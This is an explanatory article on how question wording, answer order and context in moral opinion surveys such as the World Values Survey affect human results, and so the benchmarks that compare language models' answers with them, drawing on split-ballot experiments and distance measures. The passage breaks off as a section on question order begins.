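# How question wording, answer order and context shape the moral survey results that AI models are measured against

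## How moral opinion surveys become targets for AI, and how the mismatch is measured

Moral opinion surveys ask large samples of people whether acts such as abortion, tax cheating or euthanasia are acceptable. Social scientists have used them for decades to compare countries and track change over time. In the last few years, AI researchers have started putting the same questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and measuring how far the models' answers are from the human ones. They treat a wide gap as a sign that a model misses or misstates the moral views of some population.

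Human survey results also depend on how the questions are asked. Changing the wording, an earlier question or the order of the answers can shift the results, sometimes by many percentage points. When a model's answers differ from the survey results, part of the gap may therefore come from how the interviewer asked people the question or how the researcher put it to the model. Estimating how large that part could be requires knowing exactly what the surveys ask and having a common measure of the gap between two sets of answers.

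### The two survey programmes

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies that contain nearly 95% of the world's population. It interviews a nationally representative sample in each society, using a standardised questionnaire on topics including politics, religion, family and work. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) describes it as the largest and most widely used social survey in the world, with over 800,000 data downloads a year. AI researchers mostly use wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Wave 8 started in January 2024, according to the World Values Survey (2025).

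The European Values Study grew out of an informal group of academics in the late 1970s. According to the study's *About EVS*, the group wanted to know whether Europeans share common values and whether Christian values still permeate European life. It ran its first interviews in ten countries in 1981. Affiliated groups on other continents then used the same questionnaire, producing comparable data for 26 nations. The study repeats its survey every nine years, and the 2017 wave reached 37 countries. Fieldwork for the next wave began in December 2025 with a partly renewed questionnaire, according to the study's *Survey 2026*.

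Since 2017, the European Values Study (EVS) has surveyed Europe and the World Values Survey (WVS) has surveyed countries elsewhere, each using a questionnaire it drafted independently, according to their *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. The combined file contains the questions common to both. It covers 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the EVS's *New dataset versions*. The file puts all answers on abortion in a single column, although not all respondents were asked the question in the same form.

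### The justifiable battery

In both programmes, most of the moral questions are in one battery, a run of questions that share an instruction and an answer scale. In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, the instruction begins "Please tell me for each of the following actions", and the respondent has to say whether "it can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". The instruction ends with "using this card" because the interviewer shows the scale on a printed card. The scale runs from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable", and only these two points have labels.

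The web version of the European Values Study's *Master Questionnaire* (2018) has nearly the same instruction without the card, and puts the question afresh for every act. Its scale also runs from 1 to 10, with the ends marked simply "Never" and "Always". The acts, and their places in the two lists, are these:

| Act (World Values Survey wording where both ask) | Place in the World Values Survey list | Place in the European Values Study list |
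|---|---|---|
| Claiming government benefits to which you are not entitled | 1 | 1 |
| Avoiding a fare on public transport | 2 | 11 |
| Stealing property | 3 | – |
| Cheating on taxes if you have a chance | 4 | 2 |
| Someone accepting a bribe in the course of their duties | 5 | 4 |
| Homosexuality | 6 | 5 |
| Prostitution | 7 | 12 |
| Abortion | 8 | 6 |
| Divorce | 9 | 7 |
| Sex before marriage | 10 | – |
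| Suicide | 11 | 9 |
| Euthanasia | 12 | 8 |
| For a man to beat his wife | 13 | – |
| Parents beating children | 14 | – |
| Violence against other people | 15 | – |
| Terrorism as a political, ideological or religious mean | 16 | – |
| Having casual sex | 17 | 10 |
| Political violence | 18 | 14 |
| Death penalty | 19 | 15 |
| Taking the drugs marijuana or hashish | – | 3 |
| Artificial insemination or in-vitro fertilization | – | 13 |

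Thirteen acts appear in both lists, but the questions about them differ slightly. The European questionnaire defines euthanasia in brackets as "terminating the life of the incurably sick", while the World Values Survey doesn't define it. People rate abortion straight after prostitution in the World Values Survey and straight after homosexuality in the European study. The World Values Survey's list also changes between waves. EMERGE's *World Values Survey Wave 6 2010-2012*, an entry in a catalogue of survey measures, gives fourteen acts for that wave, which don't include casual sex, terrorism or the death penalty.

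None of this proves that the answers differ because of the form. The two programmes mostly interview in different countries, so differences between the populations could explain a gap in their results just as well.

### From questionnaire to benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a reference answer for each. To build one from a survey, researchers pick questions, turn them into prompts, and use the human results as the reference. Researchers differ widely in what they take from those results.

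GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws on the World Values Survey and on polls by the Pew Research Center. In one of its tests, a model is asked how someone from a given country would respond. WorldValuesBench, from 2024, gives a model the demographic attributes of an individual, "Person X", and has it predict that person's answer in the World Values Survey. Also in 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues asked GPT models to reply as an average human being from a given country, then placed the replies on the Inglehart-Welzel map. This map arranges countries along two dimensions, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. Two of the ten questions behind it, those on homosexuality and abortion, come from the justifiable battery. A country's point on the map is an average, so a model can match it without reproducing the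 disagreement within the country.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, review these three projects and add one of the fullest recent examples. They put 101 questions from wave 7, including at least nine of the nineteen justifiable items, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in seven languages and for thirteen countries. They asked each question with four prompts. One gave only the question, in the local language. The second said that the user was from the country, the third told the model to answer as if it came from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer. For the prompts that named a country, the target was the answer distribution (the share of respondents who chose each option) among people interviewed in the matching country and language.

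The study has 21,008 rows of answers, which is the product of four models, four prompts, thirteen countries and 101 questions. Each combination therefore has a single answer, which the scoring compares with the whole distribution of people's answers. On any question where people disagree, some distance will remain whatever the model picks.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the European Social Survey because the World Values Survey is so often used to test models. They argue that current models have very likely memorised the World Values Survey's questions and results, along with papers that use it for testing. If they are right, a close match on the justifiable battery may partly reflect recall of published tables. The European Social Survey data covered 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models 47 value questions,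 twenty times each, and kept the most frequent answer. This makes reporting easier but discards any spread in the twenty answers, which is a real loss when studying the spread of opinion. They checked their results against an analysis that keeps the variation and found them robust.

Other recent work tests whether models can predict a particular person's answers, which is harder. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, gave three models the demographic profiles of 100 World Values Survey respondents and had them predict the answers to 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. The predictions were only slightly better than chance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, did much the same with the International Social Survey Programme, another long-running cross-national survey, and found that models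 generally predicted the exact answer 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. A model can score low on these tests and still get the distribution of answers right, because people with the same age, schooling and religion often disagree, and the profile alone doesn't show which side a given person took.

Small decisions by the researcher also change the results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. It varied whether the model reasons in writing before it answers, and whether it always produces its most probable text or draws at random from its probabilities. Both settings significantly affected how similar to people the models appeared, and the usual method could overstate or understate the similarity depending on the set-up.

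### What drops out on the way

The justifiable battery in wave 7 comes after 176 numbered questions. About a dozen near the end of these concern religion, including how important God is in the respondent's life, whether they believe in hell and heaven, and how often they pray. The last asks whether it is hard nowadays to decide which moral rules to follow. In the European questionnaire, the battery follows a block on democracy, which ends by asking whether rule by a strong leader, by experts, by the army or by a democratic system would be good for the country. Respondents therefore rate euthanasia soon after questions about religion in one survey and about systems of government in the other, though other acts come before it in the list.

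A model usually gets none of this. Wedgwood and colleagues preferred questions that "remain interpretable as standalone prompts", and sent the justifiable items one at a time. They kept three other batteries whole, such as the list of groups one would not want as neighbours, reasoning that respondents experience such a list as one question. The same could be said of the justifiable battery. A question that is clear on its own can still draw different answers when asked alone than when asked with the rest of its battery, so the selection rule does not solve the problem.

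The interviewer is also lost when a survey becomes a target for AI. World Values Survey interviewers must read each question exactly as written and in order, without rephrasing or clarifying, and explain that there are no right or wrong answers. Even so, the respondent is telling another person, often at home, what they think of casual sex or wife-beating. The presence of an interviewer varies between countries and over time, though. According to the European Values Study's *Methodology EVS 2017*, face-to-face interviews took about an hour, but countries could also use other modes. FORS, the centre that runs the survey in Switzerland, says in *EVS in a nutshell* that the country used both interviewers and a web questionnaire in 2017 and is using only the web in 2026. Researchers have also run a randomised test on the battery itself there.

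In a face-to-face interview, the respondent sees the scale on a show card as ten numbers in a row. A prompt has to present that scale as text. Wightman and colleagues use a sentence that asks for a whole number between a minimum and a maximum and explains what each end means. For one set of questions they kept the survey's own preamble, so the models are asked to "listen" to each description, although they receive only text. The best layout for human respondents isn't settled either. The draft web questionnaire of the European Values Study prints its ten-point scales down the page, notes that the interviewers' version has them across it, and leaves the choice open for testing.

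Translation also loses some of a question's meaning, and studies handle it very differently. National teams translate the European master questionnaire together, through a shared online tool. Wedgwood and colleagues prompted models in the language of the matching interviews. Wightman and colleagues prompted only in English, so they compare replies to English questions with answers that people in about thirty countries gave mostly to questions in other languages.

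Finally, few respondents are recorded as having no opinion, because the surveys limit when they can give that answer. World Values Survey interviewers must not offer "don't know" and record it only if the respondent brings it up. In the European web version, "I don't know" appears only after someone has tried to skip the question. For the wave 5 item on claiming benefits, IHSN's *Justifiable*, a page in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, lists 2.5% of records as "don't know" and 0.9% as no answer. Another 5% are from people who were not asked the question. Wave 5 rules let a country leave out up to twelve questions, as IHSN notes elsewhere in the catalogue.

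AI researchers then drop these records and rescale the rest to 100%. In New Zealand's wave 7 data, 933 of 1,057 respondents (88.3%) called terrorism never justifiable, according to IHSN's *Justifiable* (2024). Excluding the 39 people with no usable answer raises the figure to just under 92%. Wedgwood and colleagues tell the model to pick the closest option if it is not fully sure, and leave refusals out of the score. Wightman and colleagues leave out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. The comparison therefore excludes undecided people and undecided models, though on moral questions the undecided may be worth knowing about. The 2.5% doesn't show how many people are undecided, because the survey discourages that answer.

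### Changing the form on purpose

Question form means a question's wording, its answer options, their order, and the questions before it. The two versions of the justifiable battery differ in several of these at once. To measure the effect of any one of them on the answers, survey researchers use a split-ballot experiment. They randomly split a sample in half and give each half a different version of the question, keeping everything else the same. Because of the random assignment, the halves have the same mix of opinions apart from random error, so any difference in answers beyond that error comes from the version.

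The random error is not negligible. With n people in each half, and a share p of them agreeing, the gap between the halves has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*EVS Methodology* sets a target effective size of 1,000 for the European Values Study's national samples. If a sample of that size is split in half and opinion is evenly divided, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. A gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance.

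Experimenters mainly vary four things. They change the wording, for example by adding the European study's explanation to the word "euthanasia". They change the order of the questions, and if this shifts the answers to a question, the shift is called a question-order effect. They change the order of the answer options, for example by starting a list with "always" instead of "never". A resulting shift in answers is called a response-order effect, and it can favour options at the start of the list (primacy) or at the end (recency). Finally, they change the scale, for example by offering two options instead of ten or by including an explicit "don't know".

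Survey psychologists, following Roger Tourangeau, divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant things, judging what they add up to, and reporting that judgement using the options given. On the euthanasia item, one person understands the word as a doctor ending the life of a dying patient who asks for it, while another thinks of patients who never asked. They may recall a grandparent's last months or a sermon, and the sermon is more likely to come to mind after a dozen questions on religion. They weigh what they recall against the other acts they have just rated, then turn "yes, in some cases" into a number from 1 to 10, which is a 4 for one person and a 7 for another. Wording mainly affects understanding, earlier questions mainly affect recall and judgement, and the answer options mainly affect reporting. People who have already thought the matter through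 have less to work out on the spot, so we would expect their answers to shift less, but they still have to convert their view into a number.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Suppose a question has K options. Let p₁ to p_K be the shares of people who chose each option, and q₁ to q_K the shares in a second set of answers, which may come from a model or from other people. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

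$$TV(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-q_k|$$

The measure is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common.

Total variation distance ignores how far apart the options are. A shift from "never" to "always" costs no more than one from "never" to the option beside it. For ordered options researchers therefore often prefer the normalised Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale steps answers must move to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the most steps possible. If P_k is the share of people at option k or below, and Q_k the same for the second set, then

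$$W(p,q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-Q_k|$$

An invented example has four options for whether an act is justifiable:

| | Never | Rarely | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Absolute difference | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| People, running total | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Absolute difference of running totals | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

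The differences in the third row add up to 60 points, and half of that gives a total variation distance of 0.30. The last row adds up to 70 points, so answers have to move 0.7 of a step on average. Dividing that by 3, the largest possible number of steps, gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.23. If the model had moved the same 30% of answers only from "never" to "rarely", the total variation distance would still be 0.30 but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.10. If it had moved them all the way to "always", both would be 0.30. In general, the Wasserstein distance lies between the total variation distance and that distance divided by K − 1. On a ten-point scale the two measures can therefore differ by a factor of nine, so figures from studies that use different measures cannot be compared directly.

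For a yes/no question, total variation distance and Wasserstein distance both equal the percentage-point gap divided by 100. If 60% of people say yes to one version and 48% to another, the "yes" and "no" shares each differ by 12 points, and half the sum of those differences is 12 points, so both distances are 0.12. Older split-ballot results are therefore easy to convert, since they mostly come as percentages. Results that come as averages on a scale give only a minimum. The Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the two averages divided by K − 1, where K is the number of points on the scale. A shift of 0.9 on the 10-point justifiable scale means a distance of at least 0.10.

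Other measures are closely related to the Wasserstein distance. Wightman and colleagues take a model's average distance from individual respondents in scale steps, divide it by the number of options, and subtract the result from 1. For a model with one fixed answer, that average distance equals the Wasserstein distance before normalising, which is done by dividing by the number of steps instead.

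The effect of leaving out "don't know" answers can be measured on the same scale. If "don't know" and no answer are counted as an option of their own, dropping them and rescaling the rest shifts the distribution by a total variation distance equal to their share. For the wave 5 item on benefits, that distance is 0.036 among people who were asked the question.

Chance also inflates both distances, because neither can be negative and so random differences between samples don't cancel out. If a sample were split at random into two halves of 500 people each, all asked the same question, and their answers spread evenly over ten options, the total variation distance between the halves would average about 0.08 and the normalised Wasserstein distance about 0.02. A small distance on a ten-point scale, from a modest sample, may therefore be due entirely to chance.

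Mismatch here is the distance between a model's answers and the human answer distribution. Wedgwood and colleagues measured it with normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation distance for unordered ones, and found averages between about 0.27 and 0.35, depending on model and prompt. Form distance is the distance between the human answer distributions for two forms of the same question, both taken from a split-ballot experiment. Mismatch and form distance are in the same units if the measure and the number of options are the same.

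## Experiments that change the wording of a moral question

Norwegian researchers had asked about assisted dying in very different ways, some using blunt terms such as "killing" and "suicide", others telling the story of a suffering patient. Magelssen, Supphellen and colleagues (2016), in *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, tested how much such differences affect people's answers. In June 2015 they surveyed 3,050 members of a web panel, randomly giving each person one of four questionnaires combining two wordings with two question orders.

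One wording, called concept-focused, began with definitions of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide. People then rated statements with no scenario, such as that physician-assisted suicide "should be allowed for persons who have a terminal illness". The context-focused wording introduced the subject as "self-determined ending of life" and described a dying patient in great pain whose doctor, "after careful consideration" and at the patient's request, prescribes a lethal dose. The five answers ran from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), with no "don't know" option. Half the sample answered the questions about terminal and chronic illness first, and the other half answered them after rating assisted dying for people who are mentally ill or simply tired of life.

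| Average agreement that assisted dying should be allowed | Concept-focused | Context-focused | Milder cases first | Most controversial cases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal illness, patient takes the drug | 3.78 | 4.11 | 3.85 | 4.03 |
| Terminal illness, doctor injects it | 3.63 | 3.77 | 3.65 | 3.75 |
| Chronic illness, patient not dying | 2.84 | 3.67 | 3.03 | 3.47 |
| Mental illness | 2.02 | 2.27 | 2.03 | 2.26 |
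| Tired of life | 1.88 | 2.16 | 1.82 | 2.21 |

Both changes raised agreement in every row. The largest wording effect, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, was on the chronic illness question, where it moved the average from the "disagree" side of the midpoint to the "agree" side. That shift implies a form distance (normalised Wasserstein distance) of at least 0.21. The largest order effect, 0.44 points on the same question, implies a distance of at least 0.11. The two effects did not interact significantly, so they roughly add up. The average answers to the two most different questionnaires would therefore differ by about 1.3 points, a distance of at least 0.32.

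Magelssen and colleagues explain the order effect as a contrast, in which someone who has just rejected assisted dying for people tired of life can accept it for the dying and still feel moderate. The wording effect is harder to isolate because agreement also rose by about a quarter of a point on the statements about mental illness and tiredness of life, which were identical in both questionnaires. The introduction or the earlier questions must have caused that rise, and the design can't separate the two. Only 13.5% of the people invited completed the survey. If those who didn't care less about bioethics, they may also be easier to sway, and the effects in the whole population would then be larger.

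### Has the question changed, or only its presentation?

Only the context-focused version mentions pain, so one could object that the two versions are about different things. Magelssen and colleagues reply that most people thinking about assisted dying already have in mind a dying patient in great pain. That is a fair answer for the two questions on terminal illness, but it works less well for chronic illness, where the effect is largest. The concept-focused statement covers anyone with "an incurable chronic disease", which taken literally includes people with well-controlled diabetes. The context-focused version is about suffering that doctors cannot sufficiently relieve. A person could say no to the first and yes to the second without inconsistency.

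That suggests testing any pair of wordings by asking whether someone with a settled view, who fully understands both versions, could answer them differently without contradicting themselves. If so, the researcher has changed the question. If not, only the presentation has changed, and a shift in the answers is purely an artifact of the wording.

Bumpass (1997), in *The Measurement of Public Opinion on Abortion*, provides a clear case of a changed question. When the wording specified a first-trimester pregnancy, 55% of respondents agreed that a woman should be able to get a legal abortion for any reason. When it gave no duration, 44% did. The distance is 0.11, but nobody has to be inconsistent to produce it, since plenty of people would allow an abortion at eight weeks and not at twenty-four. The pattern across reasons fits this reading. Naming the first trimester hardly moved agreement for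 rape, fetal defects or the mother's health. It did raise agreement for women who are single, short of money or want no more children. (The order of the questions moved the "any reason" figure about as much, from 48% to 60%.)

The abortion question in the values surveys doesn't specify the stage of pregnancy or the reason for the abortion. Two respondents who choose 3 and 8 may therefore agree about every actual case but be picturing different ones when they answer.

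Even a one-word change can alter the meaning of a survey question. From 2006 to 2018, the US General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, accidentally omitted "should" from the statement that homosexual couples "should have the right to marry one another". Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, points out that after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015, it was true that they had this right, whatever a respondent thought of it. Agreement was 67.6% in 2018 without "should" and 64.4% in 2021 with it. This was not an experiment, and the survey moved from mostly face-to-face interviews to the web and telephone in between, so the drop may have little to do with the word. For years, the survey's published data combined the two versions in one variable, which made Rosenfeld's estimate of how fast opinion was changing slightly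 too high.

### A painless end, or suicide

US polls on euthanasia mix both kinds of change. Gallup's *Americans' Views on Euthanasia and Doctor-Assisted Suicide* gives the full wording of two questions about patients with an incurable disease. In the first, doctors "end the patient's life by some painless means" if the patient and family request it. In the second, the patient is in severe pain, and doctors "assist the patient to commit suicide" if the patient requests it. Gallup's *U.S. Support for Euthanasia Hinges on How It's Described* (2013) reports a poll of 1,535 adults that put the first question to half the sample and the second to the other half. Support was 70% on the first question and 51% on the second.

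The poll can't show how much of the 19-point gap comes from the word "suicide", because the two versions also differ in who performs the final act, whether the family agrees, and whether the patient is in pain. The word may lower support, since only 16% of respondents in the same poll called suicide morally acceptable. Its effect may even be larger than 19 points, because only the suicide version mentions pain, which ought to raise support. But the family's consent may also matter a great deal.

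The gap between the two wordings also changes over time. Yi reports in *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia* that it had shrunk to 5 points by 2024, 71% against 66%. Support under the suicide wording was 68% in 2001, about the same as under the other wording, and the 51% in 2013 was the lowest Gallup has recorded for it. A gap measured in one year may be a poor guide to the gap in the next.

The wording also changes how far apart groups appear. In an earlier Gallup poll, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported euthanasia, but only 57% and 52% supported doctor-assisted suicide. A researcher checking whether a model reproduces party differences would look for a 14-point gap with the first question and a 5-point gap with the second.

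Comparing separate polls, rather than random halves of one sample, doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Pew Research Center (2026) avoided the word "suicide" and found that 35% of Americans thought it morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 40% said "doctor-assisted suicide" was morally wrong. But Pew also let people answer that it is not a moral issue, and 29% did, so the difference could come from the answer options as easily as from the word.

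The values surveys' euthanasia item mentions neither pain nor a request, even with the European study's explanation, so it is closer to the concept-focused Norwegian wording than to either of Gallup's.

### Different words for the same decision

Not allowing a speech means the same thing as forbidding it, but when Rugg asked Americans about speeches against democracy in an experiment published in 1941, more of them said the country should not allow such speeches than said it should forbid them. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, note that a large replication project found the same effect in 36 samples, covering ten countries and seven languages. These results establish the direction of the effect but, because they came from convenience samples, not its size in any national population. The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher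 than "not allow", so some people who oppose the speech are reluctant to say it should be forbidden.

A similar experiment on abortion fits that explanation less well. In *When Reverse-Oriented Item Formats are Not Polar Opposites*, Turner, Crawford and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 2,204 English-speaking members of a US opt-in web panel. Half were first asked whether abortion should be legal in various circumstances, and half whether it should be illegal. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean more support for legal abortion, the averages for health-related reasons were 3.55 with the "legal" wording and 3.23 with the "illegal" wording. For social and economic reasons the effect reversed, with averages of 2.83 for "legal" and 2.99 for "illegal".

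A reluctance to outlaw things could explain the second result but not the first. Turner and colleagues point out that a habit of saying yes, or of picking the first option, can't explain both either, because it would have raised support under the "legal" wording for every kind of reason. In both cases the "illegal" wording moved the average towards the middle of the scale, as would happen if some people misread "illegal" as "legal". But the shift on health-related reasons appeared at every level of education and was largest among graduates, who should be the least likely to misread.

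Other changes of vocabulary on abortion have had little or no effect. Schuman and Presser, whose 1981 book is the classic collection of such experiments, found identical answers whether they wrote "abortion" or "end pregnancy". Singer and Couper found no significant difference in 2014 between "fetus" and "baby". Hansen's *Wording Matters* (2025) did find effects among 777 US adults, using phrases borrowed from the campaigns for and against abortion rights. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support for a right to abort "an embryo" in the first trimester was 7.52, against 7.0 for "a pre-born infant". Support was 7.61 for "physician prescribed medication" to end a pregnancy, against 7.1 for "chemical abortions". Both differences are about half a point, or 5% of the scale. Each person saw a series of statements with the same slant, so the earlier statements may account for some of the effect on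 the later ones.

### "Homosexual" and "gay"

Names for groups of people should be the purest case of a wording effect, because changing the label doesn't change who the question is about. CBS News' *Support for Gays in the Military Depends on the Question* (2010) reports the best-known result, which is also one of the largest. In a poll of 1,084 US adults, 59% favoured letting "homosexuals" serve in the military and 70% favoured letting "gay men and lesbians" serve. The same change in wording raised support for letting them serve openly from 44% to 58% and lowered opposition from 42% to 28%, according to the figures in Language Log's *Words and opinions*.

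CBS News published enough data on the first of these questions to calculate the full answer distributions. Strong support rose from 34% to 51%, while milder support fell from 25% to 19%. Counting the undecided as an option, the total variation distance is 0.17, well above the 0.11 calculated from the headline percentages. Yes/no summaries don't show shifts from mild to strong support, so form distances calculated from older published percentages may be too low.

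Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Gay Marriage Tends to be More Popular than Same-Sex Marriage*, Fernandez and Husser (2016) pooled nine telephone surveys of 6,921 registered voters in North Carolina. Support was 47.0% for "gay marriage" and 42.1% for "same-sex marriage". In the separate surveys, the advantage of "gay marriage" ranged from 12 points to minus 3, and only three of the nine results were statistically significant, so a single survey could have shown a large advantage or none. Fernandez and Husser describe the earlier evidence on the word "homosexual" as mixed: one experiment found that it lowered support for same-sex marriage, another found no significant difference, and a comparison of 138 surveys found no systematic pattern.

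The label may matter only to some people. In the 2012 American National Election Study, half the respondents answered questions about "homosexual" rights and half about "gay" rights. Smith and colleagues (2018) analysed the results in *"Gay" or "Homosexual"?*, and Motta (2017) summarised them for a general audience in *Are 'gay' and 'homosexual' the same?*. The word "homosexual" lowered support overall. Among born-again Christians, opposition to "homosexual" rights was 21% higher for the most authoritarian respondents (those who most prefer order and traditional morals) than for the least authoritarian. Among everyone else, the difference was 8%. With "gay", the two groups did not differ. Fernandez and Husser, by contrast, found no clear pattern by party, ideology or churchgoing.

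Morgan (2024), in *An Experiment on Gender-Neutral Wording Changes for the Free Expression Items*, reports that replacing "a man who admits that he is homosexual" with "a gay person" in the 2021 General Social Survey slightly raised support for letting the person give a speech, by 3.4 points. The survey then dropped the question, so nobody could check the result in 2022. Morgan is wary of the result because an effect of similar size in the 2021 question about communists had disappeared by 2022.

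The experiment closest to the values surveys' item is reported in Pew Research Center's *How question wording affects polling on the morality of homosexuality*, which concludes that Americans largely don't distinguish "homosexuality" from "homosexual behavior". In May 2025, Pew randomly assigned one of the two terms to each of 8,937 adults. The share who called it morally wrong was 39% with "homosexuality" and 41% with "homosexual behavior". A survey that large would very probably have detected a 5-point difference. The gap was 11 points among Hispanic Catholics, but fewer than 200 of them received each version, and Pew does not count the difference as significant. Pew did not test newer phrases, such as a sexual relationship with a person of the same sex.

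### Adding "the freedom" in eleven countries

Almost all these experiments come from the United States, whereas the values surveys cover most of the world. Silber and colleagues tested one American wording effect abroad. In 1974, Schuman and Presser had asked about a person who wants to make a speech against all churches and religion. They asked half their sample whether this person should be "allowed to speak", and the other half whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". Adding "the freedom" raised approval from 65.8% to 71.7%.

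Between 2013 and 2015, Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. They used thirteen probability samples, in which chance decides who is invited. The last column of the table shows the proportional change in the share of people who would refuse permission when the extra words were added.

| Sample | "Free" in anthem | Approve, without "freedom" | Approve, with "freedom" | Difference in points | Change in refusals |
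|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (Gallup) | Yes | 93.7% | 95.8% | +2.1 | −33% |
| US (TESS) | Yes | 82.0% | 85.8% | +3.8 | −21% |
| Germany (GIP) | Yes | 80.2% | 88.1% | +8.0 | −40% |
| Germany (GESIS) | Yes | 80.9% | 85.2% | +4.3 | −23% |
| Taiwan | Yes | 79.3% | 85.1% | +5.8 | −28% |
| Netherlands | Yes | 83.4% | 87.5% | +4.1 | −25% |
| Canada | Yes | 89.7% | 93.2% | +3.5 | −34% |
| Sweden | Yes | 94.2% | 95.4% | +1.2 | −21% |
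| Norway | No | 84.9% | 86.9% | +1.9 | −13% |
| Denmark | No | 92.5% | 93.0% | +0.5 | −7% |
| Iceland | No | 90.5% | 90.3% | −0.1 | +2% |
| United Kingdom | No | 86.5% | 86.3% | −0.2 | +1% |
| France | No | 79.7% | 78.7% | −0.9 | +5% |

The effect was statistically significant in the US (with the two samples combined), Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. Silber and colleagues attribute this difference to national values. They argue that the extra words add no new information but remind people that refusing permission takes away someone's freedom. That reminder should sway only those who care about freedom, so the effect should be larger in countries where people value it more.

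The first of two tests of this idea used a European Social Survey question on how much respondents resemble someone who "likes to be free and not depend on others", with answers averaged by country. The wording effect was larger in countries with higher averages, by about 4 points for each 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. This analysis also adjusted for religiosity and for approval when the wording omitted "freedom". However, it covered only eight countries, which is few for three explanatory variables. The US, Canada and Taiwan were missing, so it included only two of the five countries with a significant wording effect, Germany and the Netherlands. The survey question is also about personal independence, which isn't quite the same as letting others speak.

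The second test used national anthems and covered all eleven countries. Where the verses people usually sing contain "free" or "freedom", the extra words raised approval by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 0.2 points elsewhere. Sweden looks like an exception because 94% of Swedes already approved, which left little room for a rise. Its fall in refusals is in line with that of the other countries whose anthems mention freedom, although the Swedish result is too imprecise to rule out no effect. If anthems were irrelevant, the chance of their dividing the eleven countries this neatly by size of effect would be less than 1 in 200. That figure assumes the researchers chose to test anthems, and decided which verses counted, before seeing the results.

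The difference between the two groups of countries is probably real, and translation doesn't explain it. British, American and English-speaking Canadian respondents read the same words, but only the British did not react. The Dutch, Danish and Norwegian versions all referred to using one's freedom of expression, but only the Netherlands showed a significant effect.

It is less certain that national values are the reason. Silber and colleagues mention in a footnote that "liberty" is part of the French national motto. French has one word, *liberté*, for both liberty and freedom, so the motto contains the idea that the experiment added. Yet no effect appeared in France, even though about 20% of respondents refused permission, which left plenty of room for one. However, the French sample had only 827 people, and its result is compatible with a true effect of 4 points. A stronger test would ask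 the same respondents how much they value freedom and check whether those who value it most are the ones who react. Silber and colleagues could not do this because their measure of values came from a different survey. They did find that the effect was weaker among highly educated people, who may think of free speech without a prompt. This supports the idea that the wording acts as a reminder, but it doesn't show that national culture determines who responds to it.

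Countries ranked in much the same order under both wordings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of percentages. The wording still changed the gap between some countries considerably. Approval was 5.7 points higher in the United Kingdom than in the combined German samples when the question left out "freedom", but the gap was half a point when it was included.

Measured as form distances, these effects are small, at most 0.08. The two American samples, which both began in April 2014, differ by almost 12 points on the identical question, far more than the wording changed the result in either. This may be partly because Gallup left out people without internet access, while the other panel lent them a computer. Morgan found that replacing "he" with "this person" in this question on the General Social Survey changed approval by less than a point in both 2021 and 2022.

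### Which wording is right

A split-ballot experiment can't show which of two wordings gives a result closer to what people think. If the wordings ask different questions, the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, Bumpass's 55% is the more useful figure for a vote on a law that allows abortion in the first three months. But when the same question is only presented differently, the researcher's purpose doesn't settle the choice, and there is no outside record of people's moral views to check the answers against.

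Silber and colleagues consider both of their wordings legitimate, because they think one measures opinion when people have freedom in mind and the other when they don't. Turner and colleagues say they find it hard to tell which of their wordings is more accurate, and suggest interviewing people about how they arrive at their answers. Even when an experiment finds no difference between wordings, both could be misleading in the same direction, or they could push different people in opposite directions that cancel out.

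An average over several wordings still depends on which wordings are included. Magelssen and colleagues pooled their four questionnaires, with a warning about doing so, and reported that 51.4% of Norwegians favour assisted dying for chronic disease. With the concept-focused wording alone, the average answer fell on the disagree side. The pooled result showed a slim majority in favour because half the sample read about a patient whose suffering nobody could relieve.

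## Experiments that change which questions come first

In 1979, Schuman and Presser asked about 600 Americans two yes/no questions about legal abortion. One was about a pregnant woman who "is married and does not want any more children", and the other was about a pregnancy with "a strong chance of serious defect in the baby". Half the respondents got the question about the married woman first, and the other half got the question about the birth defect first.

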